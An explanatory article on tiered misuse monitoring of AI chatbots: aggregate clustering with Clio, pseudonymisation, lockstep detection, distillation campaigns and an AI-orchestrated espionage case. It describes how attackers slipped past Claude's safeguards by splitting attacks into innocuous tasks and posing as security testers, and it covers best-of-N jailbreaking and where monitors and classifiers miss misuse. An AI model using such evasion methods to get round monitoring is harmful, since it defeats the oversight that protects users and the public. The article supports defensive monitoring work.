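# Misuse monitoring that escalates from aggregate patterns to individual accounts

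## What is tiered misuse monitoring?

Tiered misuse monitoring lets an online service look for abuse among a very large number of users while learning as little as possible about most of them. Software first searches for patterns across many accounts, using counts and summaries that do not identify anyone. Someone looks more closely at a smaller group only when a pattern meets a condition that the service wrote down in advance, and a further condition must be met before anyone examines an individual account. AI companies have adopted the approach since about 2024. People discuss their health, money and work with chatbots, so routinely reading conversations is hard to defend, and some kinds of misuse are not visible in any single conversation.

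A case from February 2026 illustrates the second point. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They wanted to train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own models, but distilling Claude through fake accounts broke Anthropic's terms of service. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst, give insights grounded in real data and explain its reasoning. An ordinary user might send the same prompt. The campaigns stood out because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow capability.

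A reviewer who read one of those conversations, or even fifty, would have found nothing to forbid. The same is true of a spam operation described in Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement of a tool that groups and summarises conversations. In September 2024 the company found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. The coordination broke the rules, though no single conversation did, and Anthropic removed the accounts. To catch either group, a service has to compare the activity of many people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

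### The four tiers

Each tier reveals more about fewer people than the tier before it. Moving a case up a tier is called an escalation. The trigger is the written condition that permits an escalation, and the threshold is the amount of evidence the trigger requires, such as a score or a number of matches.

| Tier | What people can see | Who can see it | What moves a case on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern tier | Groups, counts and summaries across many accounts, with no account shown | Analysts | A group that matches a prohibited use, or repeats itself in a way ordinary use does not |
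| Pseudonym tier | The records of one account, linked under a code | Investigators who cannot turn the code back into a name | Evidence against that one code that passes the threshold |
| Account tier | Which account it is and, where the rules allow, its content | A few authorised reviewers | Misuse that the law or a written policy says to report |
| Outside disclosure | Whatever the service passes on about the account | Police, other companies, public bodies | Nothing further; the service cannot take the information back |

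Anthropic did not describe its work against the distillers as tiered monitoring, but most of the steps fit. The pattern was heavy, repetitive traffic concentrated on a few capabilities. Investigators then linked accounts to one another, including DeepSeek's, whose activity was synchronized, with identical patterns and shared payment methods. They used internet addresses and request metadata (technical details sent with each request) to trace accounts to the companies and, in DeepSeek's case, to particular researchers. Anthropic then disclosed technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities.

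That description has no equivalent of the pseudonym tier. A service can leave the tier out, but staff then learn who owns the innocent accounts in the same group before anyone has weighed the evidence against each one.

Reviewers can also examine a suspicious pattern more closely before moving to individual accounts. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) reports that before the 2024 US election, Anthropic's safety staff reviewed groups of conversations about politics and voting. Most of what they found was benign. When a group looked suspicious, they often ran the grouping again in more depth, read a limited number of conversations by hand, and removed accounts if the findings warranted it.

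A current example of the account tier is the rule Anthropic has applied to its most capable models since June 2026. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read a business customer's stored conversations by default. A small set of approved reviewers can read them only through a controlled path, for instance after an automated system flags something as potentially harmful. A log that the reviewers cannot alter or switch off records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

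The law can also require disclosure outside the company. AI providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says this duty overrides even a zero data retention contract, under which a provider otherwise keeps none of a customer's prompts or the model's responses after processing them. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible abuse material so people can review and report them.

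### Four kinds of data

The tiers depend on showing the same event in more or less revealing forms. Suppose a teacher called Lena Brandt asks a chatbot to mark a pupil's essay. The service could hold that request in four ways (the details are invented):

| Kind of data | The log line |
|---|---|
| Identified | 12 March 2026, 09:41:07; lena.brandt@example.com; 203.0.113.57; "Grade this Year 9 essay on the Tannery Road mill fire against my rubric" |
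| Pseudonymous | 12 March 2026, 09:41; account K7Q2; "Grade this Year 9 essay on the Tannery Road mill fire against my rubric" |
| De-identified | 12 March 2026; "Grade this Year 9 essay on the Tannery Road mill fire against my rubric" |
| Aggregate | Week of 9 March 2026: 31,400 requests to grade text against a rubric, from 412 accounts |

Identified data names the account. Pseudonymous data replaces the name with a code, such as K7Q2 for Lena Brandt, and someone keeps the means of reversing it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, still treats pseudonymous data as personal data if extra information could link it to a person (EDPB, 2025).

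De-identified data has had names and other direct identifiers removed, but the remaining details can still reveal who someone is. If a chatbot request mentions a mill fire in the user's town and a Year 9 class they teach, someone who knows the town could guess the school and narrow the user down to a few teachers. Draft guidelines from the EDPB (2026) warn that re-identification is more likely to succeed when individual records hold many fine-grained details, as chatbot requests often do. Linking such records back to a particular account or person is called unmasking. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) measured how often this works on search records prepared for release under an EU competition law. The testers tried to name the 98,501 people in the records and succeeded for 0.094% of them, or roughly 93, well below the 0.47% limit they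 had set beforehand.

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). An analyst who has K7Q2's records but no way to get the key may be in a different legal position from the service that keeps the key.

Aggregate data protects individuals by combining many accounts, so a count drawn from one account is effectively a record of that account. For this reason, Clio normally discards groups with too few accounts. However, Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the version Anthropic's safety staff use drops this minimum and lets authorised staff link results back to accounts. A summary that appears to belong to the pattern tier can therefore give those staff easy access to the account tier.

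### Linking records without naming anyone

Linkability (whether records can be tied to the same account) is easily confused with identifiability (whether the account can be tied to a person). Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) separate the two in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, and much of privacy engineering follows their vocabulary. They call two messages unlinkable if an observer cannot sufficiently tell whether they share a sender. With *n* possible senders, the observer's estimate that both came from the same one should stay close to 1/*n*, the probability from blind guessing. A code such as K7Q2 deliberately makes records linkable, since every record that carries it evidently belongs together, but it leaves out the name.

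Software can often detect misuse by linking requests from the same account, without identifying the account's owner. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets past the model's refusals. To detect this, the software only needs a record that the requests came from one account, which can be listed under a pseudonym such as K7Q2. It can even suspend the account without any employee finding out who has lost access.

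The distillation campaigns were harder because the traffic came from thousands of accounts, and each would have had its own code. Linking them took clues such as shared payment methods, which are themselves identifying. A partial remedy is to scramble each card number with a secret key so that the same card always produces the same code. Software can then detect that forty accounts share a card without anyone seeing the card number. This only works for exact matches, so it misses near ones such as neighbouring internet addresses.

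Linking also weakens identity protection over time. Each new record under K7Q2 could contain a detail that helps identify Lena Brandt, and after a year of lesson plans her colleagues could probably recognize her. The service could issue new codes every week, but then it would miss abusers who spread their work over a month.

Examining an account does not always reveal who is behind it. The distillers' accounts were fraudulent, so their registration details were of limited use, and Anthropic identified the DeepSeek researchers through request metadata instead.

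### When monitoring gets it wrong

A false positive is an innocent account or conversation that the system flags. Lena Brandt could easily become one, since DeepSeek's accounts were also sending Claude rubric-based grading tasks. In practice, Anthropic's automated classifiers have wrongly flagged programming questions about network security, the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and requests for help with CVs, apparently because CVs are full of personal details and the rules forbid tracking people.

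The detection rate is the share of abusive accounts that the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged accounts that are abusive. A service that flagged every user would have a perfect detection rate but very low precision. Lowering the threshold for flagging generally raises the detection rate and reduces precision. Precision also depends on how common misuse is. If very few accounts are abusive, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more innocent users than abusive ones.

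Of the two, the detection rate is much harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the abuse that went unnoticed. Tamkin and colleagues studied it indirectly by having a Claude model score conversations for concern and comparing those scores with the classifiers' flags. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group titled as unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. That suggests they missed some misuse, but it doesn't show how much, since some of the unflagged conversations may have been within the rules and the scores were themselves a model's judgement. The scores were still a reasonable measure, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings in a check of 200 conversations.

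The harm of a false positive grows with each escalation. At the pattern tier, it wastes a few hours of an analyst's time. At the account tier, a stranger reads someone's private conversation, and if the case is then disclosed to outside parties, the police may come to that person's home.

### Whom the controls guard against

Abusers adapt to monitoring. The distillers bought access through proxy services that resell Claude. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Abusers also study the defences, so Tamkin and colleagues declined to publish how many groups their method creates. An attacker could use that number to work out how much coordinated activity could pass unnoticed.

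Another risk is an insider, such as an employee who looks up a former partner out of curiosity or sells records for money. The restrictions at the account tier exist largely to prevent this kind of misuse.

The organisation itself is the third party, and access controls do little against it because the people who widen the purpose of monitoring also write the rules. A company might collect conversations to catch cyberattacks and later search them for something else, or stretch its definition of harm until it covers critics, without any employee breaking a rule. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* raises a version of this worry when it notes that neither company has disclosed the specific criteria by which it judges something "unsafe". It also warns that promising that employees cannot see data falls short of promising that the company's systems cannot, since software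 has to read the data to scan it.

Keeping the thresholds secret makes it harder for abusers to stay below them, but it also prevents users from checking whether the company has quietly lowered them. A company can publish its categories of misuse and its rules for approval while keeping the thresholds private, but then someone outside the company has to be able to inspect the thresholds.

### Where the idea comes from

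Tiered monitoring is older than AI chatbots. In the 1990s, researchers in intrusion detection, which searches computer logs for signs of a break-in, saw that automatic log analysis also exposed every employee's habits. *PEEPLL* (2019), a paper on pseudonymising event logs, describes how the AID system addressed this by encrypting identities so that the same user always appeared under the same code. In 2000, Joachim Biskup and Ulrich Flegel went further with a scheme that let an auditor recover a user's underlying pseudonym only after the number of suspicious events passed a threshold. In 2021, Apple announced a threshold design for finding known child abuse images among photos to be uploaded to iCloud, but later abandoned it. Clio applied pattern-first monitoring to AI conversations in 2024, and Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Two proposals that year addressed who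 should hold the data. OpenAI previewed a system that would send the full alert to the customer and only its category and severity to OpenAI. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* set out a plan to keep monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage and send flags to the customer's staff.

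## Which misuse can be seen only across many conversations or accounts?

Some misuse shows up only when a service compares records. Investigators can look for many accounts that behave alike, add up what a single account does over days or weeks, or watch for a sudden rise in how often a topic comes up. Each method needs different data and fails in different ways. Searching for accounts that behave alike is the oldest method.

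### Accounts that act in lockstep

Social networks faced this problem a decade before AI companies did, because people sell popularity on them. A customer might order 5,000 Likes by Friday, and the seller delivers them from accounts the seller controls. Each Like is a click that any user might make. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) described how Facebook could find the sellers by searching for groups of accounts that liked the same Pages at about the same times. The method used only records of which account had liked which Page and when, so nobody had to read a post.

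CopyCatch assumed that an account does a thing once, as with liking a Page. People log in and upload photos again and again, so researchers at Duke University and Facebook built a more general detector called SynchroTrap. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, set out how it works:

1. The software reduces every action to an account, a time and an object. The object is either the target of the action, such as a Page, or the internet address it came from.
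2. Two actions by different accounts match if they share an object and happen within a set time of each other, for example one hour.
3. For each pair of accounts, the software computes the Jaccard similarity, M / (A + B − M), where A and B are the two accounts' total actions and M is the number of matches. If one account uploads 10 photos from an address, another uploads 12 from it, and 8 of the uploads match, the similarity is 8 / (10 + 12 − 8), or 0.57.
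4. The software stores A, B and M each day and sums them over a week before dividing. A coincidence on one afternoon then counts for little beside a week of matching behaviour.
5. The software links every pair whose similarity passes a threshold, and puts all the accounts that a chain of links connects into one group.
6. It discards small groups. Facebook's security team set the cutoff at 200 accounts, because in groups above that size almost every account had turned out to be malicious.

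The chaining in step 5 can put accounts A and C in the same group because both resemble B, even if A and C never did anything together. Facebook therefore cancelled only those actions that matched an action by every other account in the group, and it gave suspect accounts a test, such as a CAPTCHA, that a wrongly flagged person could pass.

In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 groups containing more than two million accounts, and Facebook counted about 1.9 million of those accounts as newly detected. Security staff inspected random samples and confirmed 99.0% of the accounts flagged for Page Likes, 99.7% of those flagged for Instagram follows, and every sampled account flagged for logins, app installations or photo uploads. Even with precision this high, a 1% error rate among the 730,000 accounts flagged for Page Likes would mean about 7,300 innocent accounts flagged in a month. The samples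 also can't show how many malicious accounts the detector missed.

Lockstep detection works largely because attackers have a limited number of machines and must meet their customers' deadlines. Cao and colleagues proved an upper limit on how many accounts could act on one target within a week without being detected, but with one-hour windows that limit is a 50-digit number, so it offers no practical protection.

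Chatbots have no Pages for users to like, so an AI company has to look for something else that accounts share. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) generalised the approach to any trace of behaviour that accounts have in common. On a chatbot, the trace might be a payment card, the timing of requests or a prompt template. With Clio, which groups conversations by topic, the trace can be the meaning of the requests.

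### Three networks that Clio found

Tamkin and colleagues describe three networks that Anthropic removed after Clio put their conversations into conspicuous groups. One was a search-engine spam network, in which many accounts asked Claude for keywords about the same topic. No individual conversation broke a rule, and a shop owner who wants customers to find a website asks for the same thing.

The role-play network was different because its conversations did break a rule. Many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play, which Anthropic prohibits. A classifier might well have flagged one of these conversations, but a reviewer would have seen only one person writing erotica, and Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of that kind. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated.

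In the third case, heavy traffic from several accounts suggested policy violations, and investigation showed that the owners were reselling access to Claude. A reseller's customers may make harmless requests, such as asking for help with a cover letter. The violation depends on who is using the account, which the text of a conversation rarely reveals.

Simpler software could have caught some of this by searching for identical text. Several of the networks used formats that such a search would have missed, but Clio still grouped their requests because they meant the same thing. Grouping by meaning also includes honest people who want the same help, such as the shop owner. A group is therefore a reason to look further, and Anthropic takes no automated action based on a Clio group alone. The three case descriptions show that the method can find real networks, but they omit how many accounts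 each network had and how many other suspicious groups proved innocent, so they can't be used to compare its precision with SynchroTrap's.

### Campaigns to copy AI models

The largest documented campaigns against AI services are attempts to extract the models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on three Chinese labs. Its September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers seven, and Alibaba alone had more than nine times as many exchanges as the three labs in the February figures combined.

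| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | none | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | none | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

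The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Such a purchase leaves no unusual traffic for a provider to find. SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software, which may be how Anthropic learned of it.

Monitoring volume per account would have exposed some of these campaigns and missed others. At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from a little over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Xiaomi used more than 1,500 accounts, which averaged about 13 requests a day each, well within what a busy person might send. In one ten-day stretch, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or fewer than six a day per account.

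Other clues connected the accounts. Alibaba's software added the same prompt to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. In the campaigns from February, Anthropic matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and it matched the timing of MiniMax's traffic to MiniMax's published product plans. Anthropic now tries to trace a network of accounts to the organisation behind it instead of banning the accounts one at a time.

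Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi, Moonshot's own model, so a reviewer reading their requests would have learned a good deal about them and little about Moonshot. Anthropic's investigators found that one customer, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of a single person in Chengdu. Another was an engineer at a state-owned company whose requests contained working passwords and keys. Investigating an account can therefore expose people who never opened an account with the service.

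All of these counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it names. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic's claims have some outside support. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and another lab, StepFun, of the same conduct, but did not list Xiaomi or SenseTime. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, which began in the first week of July 2026, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

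Coordinated accounts can also deceive people outside the service. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on a network of over 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked with at least 25,000 users. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor the charges for continuing to chat were visible in any single conversation. Most of the studio's accounts belonged to reseller networks, which Anthropic often catches through general checks for account abuse.

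### One account's activity adding up

A running total can catch misuse that arrives in harmless-looking pieces. One standard method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, comes from factory quality control. Software scores each day's requests for concern and adds up whatever exceeds an allowance for normal use:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

The running total S(t) is the previous day's total plus the current day's score x(t), minus an allowance k, and it never falls below zero. Suppose k is 2. A computer security teacher whose daily scores are 1, 3, 0 and 2 has totals of 0, 1, 0 and 0. An account that scores 4 every day reaches a total of 10 on the fifth day, although no single day scores above 4. Software can keep this total under a pseudonym.

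A clear public example of misuse that builds up across many conversations is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while the human operators mostly chose targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it.

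The operators had built software that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences, as real security firms do. A reviewer who saw only one of these requests would have had to decide whether a plausible story was true. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

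The traffic was also extremely fast, with thousands of requests at its peak and several operations per second. No person could type that fast, but ordinary coding agents also work without anyone typing, so a speed limit alone would flag many legitimate developers. Far more data also went into Claude than text came out, which fitted a model sorting through stolen files better than one explaining things to a person. Anthropic used both facts to establish how much of the work the AI had done, and either could also count toward a running total.

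A service that relies on running totals can't act until enough evidence has accumulated. Separate totals for each account work even less well against a group that uses several, unless the service first links those accounts. Some of the break-ins had already succeeded when Anthropic began mapping the operation, which took ten days, and it banned accounts as it found them. In response to the attacks, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

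### A topic that suddenly grows

To find a surge, software labels each conversation by topic, counts the conversations per day or week, and compares the count with a baseline. Suppose a topic usually comes up 400 times a week. If the conversations were independent of one another, the standard deviation would be about 20, the square root of 400, so a week with 480 would be four standard deviations above normal. Real counts vary more because news stories and school terms lead many people to the same subject at once, so a sensible baseline uses the topic's own past variation. Clio's interface can colour each group of conversations by its growth rate to help analysts spot the growing ones.

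Detecting surges takes less information about individuals than detecting the other signals, because a count per topic involves no accounts. Surges are also the weakest evidence of misuse. If questions about a particular poison triple after a murder trial, nearly all of them will come from people following the news. Surges are useful mainly for showing staff where to look.

A new feature has no past use to compare with. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, its staff ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability, to find problems they hadn't predicted. Tamkin and colleagues report that the results led the company to refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. Most of the activity that Anthropic removed in its review before the 2024 US election was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which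 its rules forbid.

A sudden change in usage can be stronger evidence of misuse when it occurs within a group of accounts already under suspicion. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Thousands of unrelated customers seldom change their habits together overnight, even though many customers try a new model early.

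### Misuse that forms no pattern

None of these methods can detect misuse that happens only once. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Clio groups similar conversations, and a model then summarises what each group has in common. One request for help with a weapon, among thousands of chemistry questions, would probably be left out of the summary. Analysing more conversations doesn't help, because the group around the dangerous request grows too.

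Providers therefore need a second route, which starts from a flag on an individual request or from a tip. A single flag isn't supported by a repeated pattern, so it has to be strong enough to justify a closer look by itself. One flag is enough for suspected child abuse images, because the law requires providers such as OpenAI to report them.

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered how the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic investigated further because of the combination of this research and its planned location, a military research institute. It found that the request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform also used a zero data retention service,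 which hid the content of its requests. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

Tips from other companies can also start an investigation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for romance, investment and gambling scams, and OpenAI began investigating the group after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic combined automated safeguards with its investigators' work to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

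Flags on individual requests also miss some misuse, since a classifier finds only what it was designed to find. Two researchers used Claude to study venoms and redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of it through, because the company had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic banned their accounts in May 2026, but for using Claude from regions it doesn't serve. Aggregate monitoring and individual flags can both miss a request that is rare and outside what the classifier covers.

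## How can patterns be found without staff reading conversations?

A language model can read the conversations instead. Anthropic's tool Clio uses one model to summarise each conversation, sorts the summaries into groups by meaning, and uses a second model to name the groups. Analysts then browse the groups' names and sizes. Tamkin and colleagues published most of the prompts and test results in December 2024, so an outsider can follow the method almost step by step.

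### One conversation's path through Clio

Suppose Lena Brandt, the invented teacher, pastes in her rubric and a pupil's essay on the Tannery Road mill fire, and asks Claude to grade the essay. She ends by asking how to word a criticism kindly. The steps below are Clio's as of 2024, but the summaries and group names are made up.

Clio first draws a random sample of conversations. Analysts interested in one subject can narrow the sample by having a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation. Before the 2024 US election, they asked whether a conversation related to US politics or voting, even loosely. That question would filter out Lena's conversation, but it could appear in an unfiltered sample.

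Next, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the transcript and answers fixed questions about it. Anthropic calls each resulting attribute a facet. For one facet, the model is prompted to describe the user's overall request in at most two sentences, leaving out personal details and all proper nouns but staying specific about anything harmful. For Lena, the answer might be "to grade a school history essay about an industrial fire against a supplied rubric", which omits the road's name but still mentions the fire. The model also gives a concern score from 1 to 5, and ordinary code counts the turns in the conversation.

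A third model turns the summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, so software can treat each summary as a point in space and measure the distance between any two. The point for Lena's summary would be near "mark a geography test using a scoring guide" and far from "fix a broken dishwasher".

Clio groups the points with k-means, a standard method from the 1950s. The software places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until little changes. This reduces the total squared distance between points and their centres:

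J = Σ ‖x(i) − c(i)‖²

Here x(i) is the point for conversation i, and c(i) is the centre of its group. Analysts choose k, which can run to many thousands, according to the size of the sample. Every conversation goes into exactly one group, even if it resembles nothing else in the sample. Lena's question about wording a criticism would probably be lost at this stage, because her conversation gets only one summary and is placed in only one group.

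To name a group, a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it. It writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. The outside summaries help the model find what sets the group apart, so it titles Lena's group "Grade student essays against a supplied rubric" rather than "Help with schoolwork". Anthropic's research version of Clio then discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. Another model reads the remaining descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

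Thousands of groups are still too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the group names, divides them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate categories, assigns every group to the best remaining one, and renames each category to fit what it now contains. The process repeats until only a few categories are left. With L levels, each level is smaller than the one below it by the same factor:

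n(l) / n(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

With three levels, 1,000 groups at the bottom and 10 categories at the top, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1, so the middle level has 100 categories. Lena's group might sit under "Assist teachers with marking and lesson plans", which might sit under "Education".

Analysts see the result as a tree or a map, and can colour the map by another facet, such as language or average concern score. What they find depends heavily on the question used to summarise the conversations. If DeepSeek's rubric-based grading requests had been in the same sample, a question about the user's request could have put them in Lena's group, under the same harmless-sounding title. Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio can also group conversations by the user's prompting style. Thousands of copies of one template would then probably be grouped together, separately from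 Lena's requests.

### Accuracy and cost

Anthropic tested the whole process on synthetic conversations whose topics it already knew. Its researchers wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower topics and then full conversations across 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped the conversations without seeing the categories, then assigned each group to one of the 20. On 19,476 of these conversations, Clio was right 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

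Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations, which covered 18 unethical or dangerous subjects, such as making illegal drugs. About one conversation in six ended up in the wrong category. This figure matters more for misuse monitoring. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful subjects, which may have weakened both the summaries and the test conversations. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

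The test has a limitation that applies to both figures. Claude wrote the conversations and Claude sorted them, and real users are messier. Anthropic's staff therefore also checked a small sample of real conversations by hand:

- They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. Half of the 200 conversations were random, and Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the other half as potentially harmful. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the model tended to keep the more harmful requests and drop the rest.
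- They checked 5,904 assignments to 183 groups, and found that on average 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

A 3% error rate is small for a study of what people use Claude for, but in a suspicious group of 2,000 conversations, it would mean about 60 don't belong there.

Clio is cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about a twentieth of a cent each, with summarising accounting for $45 of the total. The estimate assumes an average conversation of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and long sessions cost much more. At the same prices, summarising 100,000 coding sessions of 50,000 tokens each would cost about $1,270, which is still far less than paying people to read them.

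### What has changed since 2024

Anthropic planned to move Clio to newer Claude models as they appeared, so the 2024 figures probably describe an older system than the one in use. Anthropic (2026) reports that three outside research groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), each used the renamed tool that spring to study about 250,000 conversations without seeing the conversations themselves.

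The pilot exposed weaknesses that the 2024 tests had not measured. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) states that the published accuracy figures cover only questions about a conversation's topic. Nobody had validated questions that ask Claude to judge behaviour or emotion. If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in every one.

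Group names can also overstate harm. The naming prompts favour clear descriptions of harm, and Claude tends to name a problem when asked to look for one. It can label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". This bias is tolerable when reviewers use the names only to decide where to look, since missing a real harm may be worse than checking a harmless group, but it becomes dangerous if anyone treats a name as evidence against the people in the group.

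Group sizes are also uncertain, because two runs on the same data produce different groups. Anthropic now recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open-ended groups for understanding what it consists of. As of May 2026, about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai covered several topics, but each received only one description.

The privacy protection makes such errors harder to find because nobody can open the conversations behind a group to check whether its name is fair. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked there still gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and Anthropic removed all results for one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording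 had misled the model.

### The research version and the safety version

The safety staff use a different version of Clio, which gives up several of the protections described above:

| | Research version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Studying how people use Claude | Finding and stopping misuse |
| Conversations | Consumer accounts | Consumer accounts and some traffic from developers who build on Claude |
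| Groups with few accounts | Clio discards them | Clio keeps them |
| Private details in group descriptions | A model removes descriptions that contain them | No such check |
| Link to accounts | None in the results | Staff can trace results to individual accounts |
| Who sees the results | Analysts and, since 2026, outside researchers | A small number of authorised staff |

Both versions exclude trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements. Tamkin and colleagues mention dropping only the minimum group size and the check on descriptions, so the models are presumably still instructed to leave personal details out of summaries.

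Enforcement would be difficult with the research version. One account that sends 40,000 spam requests could form a group of its own, and the minimum number of accounts per group would remove it. The reselling operation that Clio uncovered involved only "several accounts", which might also have been too few. The check on descriptions could also hide misuse. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures can hide groups about public figures or organisations, and one of these could be a campaign to impersonate an election official or defraud a particular company. To ban accounts, Anthropic also has to know which ones the conversations came from.

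Software could trace a group to codes such as K7Q2 first, but Tamkin and colleagues describe no such pseudonym tier.

Linking results to accounts weakens any claim that Anthropic's first tier is anonymous. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users that employees get no access to raw conversations when they use Clio for research, but that safety results can be linked back to individual accounts. The research results omit the means of tracing people, though whether this protects them needs testing. The safety use is a confidential search, protected mainly by a rule about who may look. Staff still start from groups, which is better than starting from a list of customers, but the data itself doesn't stop them from tracing a group to individual accounts.

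A consumer's conversation can go through either version without its owner knowing which. When a research run finds a group that breaks Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team. Those results name no accounts, so the team would presumably need its own run to find them. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, a third-party reading of the company's terms, notes that Anthropic also keeps the ability to re-identify flagged content after separating it from an account, so that it can enforce its rules.

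### From a suspicious group to removed accounts

In the documented case of the spam network, Clio put the network's keyword requests into one group, which a few designated members of the Trust and Safety team then reviewed. Anthropic authorises these staff to read conversations by hand, in a secure environment, when the conversations have been flagged for breaking the rules. Clio's interface lets authorised staff open representative conversations directly from a group. The team then investigated the accounts further before removing them.

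Reading the conversations could not have settled this case, so the reviewers had to examine the accounts. They did this on suspicion and found proof afterwards. They could also have examined any innocent shop owner whose request for keywords was in the same group as the spammers' requests.

Anthropic still takes no automatic action based on a group alone, and Tamkin and colleagues say that doing so would need more rigorous analysis and human oversight. Having a person check each account can prevent the shop owner from being banned, but that person still has to look at the shop owner's account.

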